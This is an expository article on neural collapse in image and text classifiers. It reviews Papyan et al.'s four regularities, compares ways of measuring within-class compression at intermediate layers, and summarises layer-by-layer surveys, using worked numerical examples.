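# Neural collapse and the compression of features across the layers of trained classifiers

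## What neural collapse is

Neural collapse is a pattern in the last layer of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. It appears when training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. All the examples of one class end up at almost the same point, and the points for the different classes spread out evenly, as far apart as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described the pattern in image classifiers and named it.

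The pattern is odd because the task doesn't require it. A large network can fit its training set in many ways that leave the examples of a class scattered. The pattern also describes only one layer, near the top of the network, and a deep network has many layers below that, sometimes more than a hundred. Much research since 2020 has studied how the pattern builds up with depth.

### Features, class means and spread

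A classifier of this kind is a stack of layers with a linear decision on top. Roughly, each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function, and the result is the next layer's input. The vector that the network computes for one input at a given layer is that input's *features* at that layer (or its *representation*; the two words mean the same thing here). Write h for the features at the last layer. The decision on top has a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class c, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score

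⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors. A rule of this form cuts the feature space up with flat boundaries. So the network can label every training example correctly only if the layers below have moved the classes to places where flat boundaries can part them. That property is *linear separability*.

The *class mean* μ_c is the average of the features of all training examples in class c, and the overall mean μ_G is the average over all training examples. Two matrices then describe how the features scatter. The *within-class covariance* Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples, with each example set against the mean of its own class. The *between-class covariance* Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. If every class has the same number of examples, the two add up to the total covariance of the features:

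Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W.

This holds because an example's deviation from the overall mean is its class mean's deviation from the overall mean plus its own deviation from the class mean. The second term averages to zero within each class, so the cross terms vanish.

Suppose each example has a single number as its feature, with class A at 1 and 9 and class B at −1 and −9. The class means are 5 and −5, and the overall mean is 0. Every example is 4 from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 16. Each class mean is 5 from the overall mean, so the between-class variance is 25. The total variance is (1 + 81 + 1 + 81)/4 = 41, the sum of the two.

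Papyan and colleagues call the part of training after the training error reaches zero the *terminal phase of training*. Gradient descent continues to adjust the weights in this phase because the loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If there are ten classes and the correct class scores 2 points higher than each of the others, the network is right, but its probability for the correct class is only about 0.45 and the loss is about 0.8. If the lead grows to 10 points, the answer is the same and the loss drops to about 0.0004.

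### The four regularities

Papyan and colleagues define neural collapse as four changes that happen together as training continues. C is the number of classes, and an arrow means "tends to".

- NC1, variability collapse. The features of each example converge to their class mean, so the spread inside each class disappears: Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame. After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means become equally long, ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0, and every pair of them comes to have the same cosine, cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_c′ − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1).
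- NC3, self-duality. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means. If M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means and W the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors, then Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0.
- NC4, nearest class mean. The network's decision becomes the same as picking the class whose mean lies closest to h: argmax_c (⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

The long name in NC2 belongs to a simple object. A *simplex equiangular tight frame* is a set of C equally long vectors with the widest equal angles that C vectors can have. The value −1/(C − 1) follows from one line of algebra. With equal class sizes the centred class means add up to zero. Rescale them to length one and take the squared length of their sum. It contains C terms equal to 1 and C(C − 1) terms equal to the common cosine, so

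0 = C + C(C − 1) cos θ, and cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

Wider is impossible, since a larger angle between every pair would make a squared length negative.

For three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle 120 degrees, so the class means sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. For ten classes, as in a digit recogniser, every pair has cosine −1/9, an angle of about 96.4 degrees. Each of the ten vectors can be written as a list of ten numbers, with 0.949 in the place of its own class and −0.105 in the other nine. The squared length is 0.9 + 9 × 0.0111 = 1, and the inner product of any two is −0.2 + 8 × 0.0111 = −0.111. The largest possible separation shrinks as the number of classes grows. With a thousand classes the cosine is −1/999, and the angle is barely more than 90 degrees.

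The ten numbers in each vector add up to zero, so the frame needs only nine dimensions. In general, a perfect frame requires that the number of classes be at most the feature dimension plus one. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) states this condition, which ordinary image classifiers usually meet. Equal class sizes matter too, because when some classes have far fewer examples than others, the means of the rare classes can merge, as Fang and colleagues found in 2021.

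The four regularities are not independent. Suppose NC1, NC2 and NC3 hold exactly, and the offsets b_c are the ones that go with them. Then the decision picks the class with the largest inner product ⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩. Now expand the squared distance to a class mean:

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term is the same for all classes, and by NC2 so is the last. The class with the largest inner product is therefore the one at the smallest distance, which is NC4. Papyan and colleagues also proved that NC3 and NC4 both follow if the features satisfy NC1 and NC2 and the linear classifier on top is either the best one for squared error or the one with the widest margin. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy converges to the widest-margin classifier when the features are fixed. NC1 and NC2 are therefore the more surprising properties, since the final classifier's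 behaviour mostly follows from them.

### What the 2020 study measured

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional network that were standard at the time: VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, which adds each block's input to its output; and DenseNet, which feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. The seven image datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10 (small photographs), and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They balanced the datasets where necessary so that every class had the same number of examples, and did not use data augmentation or dropout.

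They trained each network on each dataset at several learning rates, ten for ImageNet and 25 for each of the other datasets, for a total of 3 × 10 + 6 × 3 × 25 = 480 models. For each pairing of network and dataset, they kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set), so the published curves show 21 networks. Training ran for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the rest. They defined the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.6% on ImageNet and 99.9% on the others. They set these thresholds below 100% because several of the datasets contain wrong labels, which can keep a network from ever fitting every example.

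All four regularities strengthened as training went on. For NC1, the study tracked Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, which measures the within-class spread relative to the between-class spread (⁺ marks a generalised inverse). This fell in every pairing of network and dataset, and kept falling well into the terminal phase. For NC2, the lengths of the class means became more alike, the cosines between pairs of means varied less, and the average gap between those cosines and −1/(C − 1) shrank towards zero. For NC3, the weight vectors and class means, rescaled to a common size, moved closer together. For NC4, the share of test images on which the network's answer differed from that of the nearest training-class mean tended to zero.

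They also reported two benefits. Test accuracy was higher at the last epoch than at the first epoch of zero training error in 18 of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The largest gain was for DenseNet on STL10, from 67.79% to 70.81%. Accuracy fell for DenseNet on CIFAR100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, where DenseNet lost 2.66 points. They chose models by last-epoch test error, which biases the comparison towards late gains, and the table cannot separate the effect of collapse from the effect of training longer.

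The other benefit is robustness, which the researchers measured by looking for the smallest change to each of 100 test images per pairing that would alter the network's prediction. The size of that change, relative to the image, grew during training, mostly in the terminal phase. The median improvement was 0.025 and the mean 0.245, so a few pairings must account for most of the mean.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) repeated the NC1 measurement on five of the seven datasets and confirmed it in most settings. Collapse was incomplete in some. VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 reached zero training error but kept non-negligible variation within classes. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree, beginning before the terminal phase and continuing slowly through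 it. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2025) has since proved the result stated in its title.

Everything above describes training examples, except the NC4 count. Hui and colleagues found no collapse on test images in any setting they tried. The original researchers, in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), said that they did see it on test data, "but at a much slower rate". These findings differ less than they seem to, because Hui and colleagues also saw some shrinking on test images but would call it collapse only if the spread became negligible. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* disagrees more strongly, saying that inspection of feature layers, in artificial networks and in a visual area of the brain, "does not support" the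 hypothesis. If the images in those inspections were new to the network, the features of its training examples could still have collapsed.

### Separable classes and collapsed classes

Neural collapse is a stronger condition than class separation, so a network can separate the classes without collapsing them.

Collapse implies that the classes are linearly separable. If every example sits exactly on its class mean (NC1) and no two means coincide, then picking the nearest mean classifies every example correctly. This rule is linear because the squared distance to μ_c is ‖h‖² − 2⟨μ_c, h⟩ + ‖μ_c‖², and the first term is the same for all classes, leaving a weight vector and an offset for each class. NC2 adds that the gap between the right class and the wrong ones is equal for all classes and as wide as the length of the means allows.

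A classifier can label every example correctly without its features having collapsed. In the small example with one feature, suppose class A is at 1 and 9 and class B is at −1 and −9. A threshold at zero labels all four points correctly, but the features are far from collapsed, with a within-class variance of 16 and a between-class variance of 25. Moving each point to its class mean, 5 or −5, collapses the features without changing the threshold or any of the labels. Hui and colleagues likewise observe that two networks can have identical decision boundaries while only one is collapsed.

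*Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats separability by nearest class mean, where each example is closer to its own class's mean than to any other, as a weaker form of neural collapse. This condition is stricter than linear separability. If both examples of class B are moved to −1, the threshold at zero still separates the classes, but the class means are now 5 and −1, and the class A example at 1 is closer to class B's mean. The condition is weaker than NC1 because a class may still be quite spread out.

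Real networks can also separate classes without collapsing. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewards spread within classes and closeness between class means, the opposite of collapse. Their clustering measure dropped briefly and then rose for the rest of training, which means the classes became looser, and the angles between class means drifted away from the ideal frame. Training and validation accuracy did not suffer. Because the intervention is artificial, the result is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it shows that a classifier can work without collapsing.

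For ordinary training, the better evidence is about timing. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) trained a small four-layer network on MNIST, starting from weights eight times their usual scale. This produces *grokking*, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training set. The within-class spread fell only after training accuracy saturated, as test accuracy rose, and it fell sooner with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Sakamoto and Sato also proved that, for networks trained with squared error, the number of steps that guarantees a good fit does not depend on the weight decay λ, while the number that guarantees a small within-class spread grows like 1/λ. These are upper bounds, so they allow a long gap between fit and collapse but don't prove that one occurs, and the evidence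 for the gap is the MNIST experiment.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) reports that fine-grained structure within classes can coexist with neural collapse, since the features in a class can vary in a structured way even when they vary very little.

### The layers before the last

Papyan and colleagues recorded features only at the last layer. Their 2020 measurements would be identical for two networks with the same perfectly collapsed features at that layer, even if one compressed each class a little more at every layer and the other did all the compression in its last few layers.

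Hui and colleagues first looked at the lower layers in 2022. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 1,000 MNIST images and measured the relative within-class spread at each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the second collapsed later and less, and the first collapsed least. They named this "cascading collapse" but called it preliminary, because they could not tell whether the spread in the lower layers would reach zero with more training or level off. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker (2023) still wrote that researchers had studied collapse only in the final layer. In *Are all layers created equal*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) noted that the experiments on layer-by-layer collapse came mostly from small networks on simple tasks, and the theory from linear networks. The 2020 study therefore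 left open how the layers below the last one change the classes, and whether they all do so in the same way.

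## How compression is measured at a given layer

Researchers can compute the quantities from the 2020 study at any layer. They freeze the network, run the training examples up to that layer, and compute the class means and covariances of the features there. This gives two matrices per layer, often with thousands of rows each, but plotting compression against depth requires a single number per layer. Researchers can get that number in several ways, and the choice can determine whether a layer appears to compress the classes at all.

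Within-class spread alone is not enough to measure compression, because it depends on the scale of the features. The total within-class variance over all coordinates is Tr(Σ_W), where Tr is the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. If a layer multiplies every feature by 0.1, Tr(Σ_W) falls a hundredfold, but the class means also move ten times closer together, so no example becomes easier to classify. The measures below therefore either compare one spread with another or count something that doesn't depend on scale.

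### Spread within classes against spread between them

The ratio that Papyan and colleagues used for NC1 is also the usual choice at lower layers. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, call it *separation fuzziness*:

D = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺).

Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse, because the centred class means add up to zero and so span at most C − 1 directions. The generalised inverse Σ_B⁺ inverts the matrix along those directions and is zero along all the others. Let v₁, v₂, … be the principal directions of the class means, and β₁, β₂, … the between-class variances along them. Then

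D = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀ Σ_W vᵢ) / βᵢ.

One measure of compression at a given layer is the ratio of within-class variance to between-class variance, summed over the directions in which the class means differ. Within-class variance in any other direction is not counted.

Papyan and colleagues divide this sum by the number of classes, C, while He and Su don't. The division doesn't change the shape of the curve within one network, since C is the same at every layer, but it matters when comparing datasets. If each direction contributes 0.01, the undivided sum is 0.09 for ten classes and 9.99 for a thousand, while the divided sum is about 0.01 in both cases. He and Su also weight each class by its number of examples when they compute Σ_B, which changes the result only if the classes differ in size.

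A simpler measure compares total variances, without an inverse:

Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B).

This *trace ratio* comes from *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022), which shows that it strictly decreases along an idealised training path. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues also use it in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), and point out that it depends only on the class labels and the inner products between pairs of training examples, so a theory that predicts those inner products also predicts the ratio.

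Fuzziness and the trace ratio can give very different results for how much a layer compresses the classes. Suppose a layer has two features and two classes of equal size, with class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently, with variance 0.04 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The between-class variance is 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second, so fuzziness counts only the first axis and equals 0.04/1 = 0.04. The trace ratio counts both axes and equals (0.04 + 4)/1 = 4.04. If the next layer shrinks the second axis tenfold, the variance along it falls from 4 to 0.04. Fuzziness stays at 0.04, but the trace ratio drops about fiftyfold, to 0.08.

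Both measures are correct here, but fuzziness is the better guide to how easily the classes can be told apart, because the second axis carried no information about the class and shrinking it didn't help to separate them. However, NC1 requires Σ_W to go to zero in every direction, and fuzziness, the usual measure of NC1, can be exactly zero when Σ_W is not. This would happen if the variance along the first axis vanished and the variance of 4 along the second remained.

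The trace ratio also has a weakness. With three or more classes, it can be low even when two classes still overlap. Suppose three classes have means with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and a within-class variance of 0.04 along each. The trace ratio is 0.08/1.01, again about 0.08, which suggests strong compression. But two of the class means are only about 0.24 apart, and the examples of each class have a standard deviation of 0.2 in that direction. If the classes are normally distributed, a nearest-mean rule confuses those two about 27% of the time. Fuzziness is much higher, at 0.04 + 4 = 4.04, because it divides by the small between-class variance along the second axis.

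Rotations and changes of overall scale leave fuzziness exactly unchanged. Other linear maps can change it greatly when the class means span only some of the directions, although He and Su say that linear transformations leave it roughly unchanged. In the two-class example, let a layer add half of the second coordinate to the first. The class means do not move, but the variance along the first axis becomes 0.04 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.04, so fuzziness rises from 0.04 to 1.04. The layer has lost no information, because subtracting half of the second coordinate from the first would reverse the change.

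*Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) uses the within-class share of the total variance, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T). This share runs from 0 to 1 and ranks layers in the same order as the trace ratio, because a trace ratio of r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r). The paper counts a layer as collapsed when its share is below about 0.2, which corresponds to a trace ratio of about 0.25. As the paper notes, this is a weaker requirement than the original NC1, since a share of 0.2 is well above zero. However, a layer can have a tiny fuzziness and still fail this test, as the first layer of the two-class example does with a fuzziness of 0.04 and a share of 0.80.

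*Class-distance normalised variance* works on pairs of classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define it for classes i and j as

V(i, j) = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²),

where Var_i is the average squared distance of class i's examples from their mean, and they average V over all pairs. This is cheap to compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, list it among the alternatives to fuzziness, whose generalised inverse becomes expensive for large models, though they themselves use fuzziness divided by C. When the class means form a perfect simplex frame, the average is simply the trace ratio times (C − 1)/(2C). When they don't, the pairs are more informative. In the three-class example V is 1.33 for the overlapping pair and 0.02 for each of the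 others, so looking at the worst pair reveals what the trace ratio hides. The measure still treats spread in all directions alike, including directions that have nothing to do with the difference between the two classes. Its inventors call it essentially the same as the 2020 definition, which is fair for a fully collapsed layer. In the first layer of the two-class example, though, V is 1.01 and fuzziness is 0.04.

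### Counting correct classifications

Another approach is to apply a simple classifier to a layer's features and check its answers. The nearest-class-mean rule of NC4 works at any layer, with the class means taken from that layer's features. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measure the share of examples on which the rule's answer differs from the whole network's. Parker does the same. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, compare the rule's answers with the true labels instead. They define the network's *effective depth* as the lowest layer at which the rule's error rate falls to some small ε.

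Once the network fits every training example, its answers on the training data match the true labels, so a rule's disagreement with the network equals its error against those labels. On test data the two measures can differ. If the network is right on 90% of test images and the rule at some layer reproduces all its answers, including its mistakes, the disagreement is zero and the error is 10%.

A *linear probe* is a new linear classifier trained on the features of one layer while the network is frozen. Its accuracy is used in place of that of the nearest-mean rule. Alain and Bengio used probes in this way in 2017. A probe can find any flat boundary, while the nearest-mean rule has to use the boundary halfway between the class means, so a layer can do well with a probe and badly with the nearest-mean rule. This happens with the layer that added half of the second coordinate to the first. If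 the classes are normally distributed, the nearest-mean rule gets about 16% of examples wrong after that layer, while the best linear classifier still gets only about three in ten million wrong.

Both counts stop changing once they reach zero errors, even if later layers compress each class further. Probes have an additional problem at wide layers, because a linear classifier can fit any labels on N points in general position if the features have at least N − 1 dimensions. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 features, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A probe on that layer can therefore reach perfect training accuracy even with random labels, so only its accuracy on held-out images is informative.

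### Measures that need no labels

When there are no classes to compare, as with a model trained to predict the next word, we can still measure how many directions the features occupy. If the features of N inputs are the rows of a matrix Z, the singular values of Z measure how far the cloud of points extends along each of its principal directions.

*Numerical rank* usually means the number of singular values of Z above some small fraction of the largest, such as a thousandth. It depends on the cut-off, and it gives a direction barely above the cut-off the same weight as the largest. *Stable rank* needs no cut-off. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, ‖Z‖_F²/‖Z‖₂². It never exceeds the true rank, and it is close to 1 when a single direction dominates.

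The same layer can lower or raise the stable rank, depending on what goes into the matrix. With all examples pooled, the stable rank in the two-class example falls from 1.26 to 1.04 as the second axis shrinks. Rangamani and colleagues instead take the examples of one class and subtract their class mean, which requires labels. Measured this way, the stable rank rises from 1.01 to 2, because each class starts out stretched along one direction and ends up spread equally in both.

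*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. It can be much lower than the rank. Points along a curve that winds through a hundred dimensions may have rank 100, but one coordinate is enough to say where on the curve a point lies. One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count the neighbours within some radius of a point. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. In separate 2019 studies, Recanatesi and colleagues and Ansuini and colleagues tracked measures of dimension through the layers of classifiers. Intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on size, so shrinking an axis doesn't change it unless the axis vanishes.

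*Matrix-based entropy* turns the whole set of singular values into one number. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, take the matrix of inner products K = ZZᵀ, whose eigenvalues λᵢ are the squared singular values of Z, and define

S_α(Z) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σᵢ (λᵢ/Tr K)^α.

The most common choice is the limit α → 1 of the Rényi entropy S_α, which gives the Shannon entropy S₁ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ of the eigenvalue shares pᵢ = λᵢ/Tr K. If n directions share the variance equally, S₁ is log n, so exp(S₁) works as a count of directions. As α → ∞, exp(S_α) approaches the stable rank of the feature matrix Z. Since S_α never increases with α, the stable rank is at most exp(S₁).

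Skean and colleagues apply the formula in two ways. For *prompt entropy*, the rows of Z are the token vectors of one text (a token is a word or part of a word). For *dataset entropy*, each row is the average token vector of a different text. If a layer gave every text the same widely spread set of token vectors, prompt entropy would be high and dataset entropy would be zero. Dataset entropy doesn't depend on how the tokens of a text are arranged around their average.

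The formula also doesn't subtract the mean. Four tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. Adding the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to all four, to each token lowers the entropy to 0.05, though the distances between the tokens stay the same. A low prompt entropy can therefore mean that the tokens have moved closer together or only that they share a large common component.

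The table shows the measures for the two-class example before and after the layer that shrinks the second axis. The error rates assume normally distributed classes.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzziness | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fuzziness divided by C | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Trace ratio | 4.04 | 0.08 |
| Within-class share | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Nearest-class-mean error | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
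| Best linear probe's error | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| Numerical rank | 2 | 2 |
| Stable rank, classes pooled | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix-based entropy, S₁ | 0.51 | 0.16 |

### The dispute over mutual information

An earlier argument about compression in neural networks used a different quantity, the mutual information between the input and a layer's features, which is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the input. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described training in terms of an *information bottleneck*, in which a layer keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards other information about the input. They called this discarding compression. According to Rangamani and colleagues, later work by Saxe and colleagues (2018) traced the effect to the choice of architecture and activation function, and Goldfeld and colleagues (2019)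 traced it to the type of binning used to estimate the mutual information.

Binning can strongly affect the measured mutual information. Suppose the data are 1,000 equally likely images and a layer gives each one different features. The features then identify the image exactly, so the mutual information between the image and its features is log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, even if the features within each class are nearly identical. To get a value that varies between such layers, one has to round the features into bins, and the value then depends on how many images share a bin. Activation functions that flatten out at −1 and 1 tend to push many images into the outermost bins, unlike those that grow without limit.

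*Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* (2023) estimated mutual information with matrix-based entropy and found that the compression phase was more prominent on training data than on test data. The variance ratios above need no bins, which is one reason to prefer them, though they measure geometry rather than information.

### Choices that move the numbers

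Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same network and get different curves if they define "the features at a layer" differently.

In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a stack of grids, one per channel, and each grid records where in the image a pattern occurs. Parker flattens the stack into one long vector. The alternative, pooling, averages each channel over its grid. Take one channel with four positions, and a class whose images all contain the same pattern at strength 1, each at a random one of the four positions. Flattening gives four different feature vectors, with a total within-class variance of 0.75. Pooling gives every image the value 0.25, so the variance is zero. Flattening therefore counts differences in position as spread within the class, while pooling removes them before the measurement. He and Su suggest that a measure designed around convolution kernels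 might give clearer results for these networks than fuzziness does.

The same issue arises with text. Ben-Shaul and Dekel pad every sentence to 32 tokens so that all the feature vectors have the same size, while Skean and colleagues average over tokens for their dataset measure.

The measurement also depends on whether the features are read before or after the activation function. Parker reads them after it. The common ReLU function sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If one unit gives class A the values 1 and 3 and class B the values −1 and −3, the trace ratio before the ReLU is 1/4 = 0.25. Afterwards class B sits entirely at 0, which is perfect collapse for that class, but the class means are only half as far apart and the ratio rises to 0.5/1 = 0.5. With other values the ratio could fall instead. He and Su regard the non-linear step as crucial to how fuzziness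 changes with depth, since a linear step roughly preserves it. To the extent that they're right, a reading before one layer's activation is close to a reading after the previous layer's, and the two conventions give curves about one layer apart.

In a residual network, each block computes h + F(h), where h is the block's input and F consists of two or three layers that a skip connection bypasses. A measurement taken inside F misses the part of the signal carried by the skip connection. He and Su therefore treat each whole block as one unit in ResNets and DenseNets, and the regular pattern they report for ResNets appears only at that scale. Rangamani and colleagues plot a ResNet-50 at nearly 50 layers, whereas Ben-Shaul and Dekel measure their ResNets at six points: the ends of the four main stages, the pooling step and the final classifier. A rise and fall inside a stage would not show up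 in their curve.

The results also depend on which data are used. Parker uses only training data, while Ben-Shaul and Dekel report results on both training and test data. If test examples are compared with the training mean of their class, their average squared distance from it is their spread around their own test mean plus the squared distance between the test and training means, so a high value could come from either part. The classes can also differ from those the network learned. Li and colleagues measured an ImageNet network's layers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

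The number of examples also has an effect, mostly in the early layers. A class mean computed from a few images is itself noisy, and the noise makes the classes look further apart than they are. For normally distributed classes, Gawade and colleagues derive what the trace ratio comes to with n examples in each of C classes:

(n − 1) / (n s + 1 − 1/C),

where s is the true between-class variance divided by the true within-class variance. Suppose there are ten classes and s is 0.01, so that the true trace ratio is 100. With 100 images per class, the number He and Su used by default, the formula gives 52. With 5,000 per class, which Parker used for MNIST, it gives 98. The error fades once the classes are well separated, so a small sample lowers the start of a depth curve much more than its end, and the drop from the first layers to the last looks smaller than it is.

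## What surveys of trained classifiers find at each layer

Since 2022, four surveys have measured the features of trained classifiers layer by layer. In most of the networks they cover, examples of the same class are closer together in deeper layers, relative to the distance between classes, and the nearest-class-mean rule makes fewer errors. The surveys differ on which layers account for most of this change, and they report several exceptions to the pattern.

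| Survey | Networks | Data | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Shaul and Dekel | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, BERT | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, four text tasks | Mismatch between the nearest-class-mean rule and the network |
| Rangamani and colleagues | Fully connected (10 hidden layers), convolutional (20 main layers), ResNet-18, -34 and -50 | MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Within-class share of the variance |
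| Parker | Fully connected (6 layers), VGG11, ResNet-18 | MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Fuzziness divided by C |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNets, VGGs, Swin Transformers, Vision Transformers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Class-distance normalised variance, summed over pairs |

Ben-Shaul and Dekel retrained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort sentences into two classes. Swin and Vision Transformers are image networks that divide a picture into patches and compute each patch's features from a weighted mix of other patches, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters over the image.

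### The layer at which collapse begins

Rangamani and colleagues trained their networks with squared error and weight decay for 350 epochs. In each network that collapsed at the last layer, the within-class share of the variance stayed, from some earlier layer onward, below about 0.2, their threshold for a collapsed layer.

Any curve that falls towards zero has to cross 0.2 somewhere, so it isn't very surprising that such a layer exists. It is more interesting that the other three properties appear in the same layers. The class means approach a simplex frame, most clearly near the output, and the nearest-class-mean rule is about as accurate as the whole network.

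NC3 needed a new definition because below the last layer a weight matrix has no row for each class. Rangamani and colleagues compare the subspace spanned by the centred class means with the subspace spanned by the C strongest input directions of the weights. They compute the principal angles between the two, which are the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, then the next smallest, and so on. If the subspaces coincide, the average cosine of these angles is 1. In the collapsed layers, this average is far higher than at the start of training, and the top C singular values of the weights are nearly equal. If the subspaces coincided and these singular values were exactly equal, the weights would preserve the angles between the centred class means.

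Another experiment tested whether the collapsed layers need to be trained. It replaced the weights of the upper layers of the fully connected network with fixed simplex frames and trained only the layers below, on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but also fixing layers lower than 6 did. This fits the idea that the lower half of the network does the hard part of the classification, although both datasets are easy and the experiment covers only one architecture.

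The pattern is weaker in the convolutional networks. In their first collapsed layers, the class means still differ noticeably in length and in the angles between them, and the top singular values of the weights stand out less from the rest. The residual networks follow the pattern except for NC3. Their features and weights line up best at the layers just before a residual connection and less well inside a block. A likely reason is that the skip connection carries the class means past the block regardless of the weights inside it, so those weights don't have to line up with the means as closely.

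Two convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on FashionMNIST for 600 epochs each, didn't collapse at all. The within-class spread stayed high until the last layer, the class means did not form a simplex frame, and the nearest-class-mean rule did poorly at the intermediate layers. Rangamani and colleagues found these networks while searching for the training settings that best produced collapse, and they leave open which conditions matter. They chose the settings behind the regular curves in the rest of the study partly because collapse appeared, so the study is good evidence that the pattern can occur below the last layer but weaker evidence of how often it does.

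### Does most of the compression come early?

Parker also trained with squared error, but with a much weaker weight decay of 10⁻⁵. The within-class spread falls through the early layers and then levels off, so Parker concluded that almost all of the within-class compression happens in the early layers. The angles between the class means, however, keep approaching those of the simplex frame through the full depth of the network. The lengths of the class means also become more alike with depth, though less steadily.

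The mismatch of the nearest-class-mean rule also levels off, but later than the spread does. Parker's explanation is that the rule needs both tight classes and well-separated means, so it can keep improving after the classes stop tightening. On MNIST and SVHN, the mismatch reaches zero in fairly shallow layers. Versions of the networks with tanh and leaky ReLU activations gave largely the same results.

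Whether the early layers do most of the compression depends on how it is measured. Suppose fuzziness at four successive layers is 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. In absolute terms, nearly all the compression happens in the first step, which accounts for 9 of the 9.99 units of the total drop, and on a linear axis the curve looks flat from the third layer on. In proportional terms, all the steps contribute equally, because each divides fuzziness by ten, and on a logarithmic axis the four values lie on a straight line.

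The choice of axis matters when comparing the surveys. Rangamani and colleagues plot the within-class share on a logarithmic axis and the other three properties on linear ones. Parker describes the early fall as linear in depth, but a straight line means equal amounts per layer on a linear axis and equal factors per layer on a logarithmic one. If Parker's claim is about amounts, the later layers could still be compressing each class by large factors, at values too small to see. Claims about whether a property rises or falls are safer, because they hold on both kinds of axis.

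CIFAR-100 is the exception in Parker's study. The networks trained on it show no significant decrease in within-class spread over training, and the values at the different layers look mostly like noise. The nearest-class-mean mismatch falls, but it reaches zero only in the final layers. Parker does not explain why and suggests tests on other hard datasets.

One possible cause is the fuzziness measure itself. With 100 classes, it sums over 99 directions, and a few in which the class means barely differ can dominate the total. Zhou and colleagues use a measure with no matrix inverse, and in their networks the within-class spread on CIFAR-100 does shrink with depth. This suggests that the measure is the cause, but they also trained larger networks with data augmentation and stronger weight decay, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

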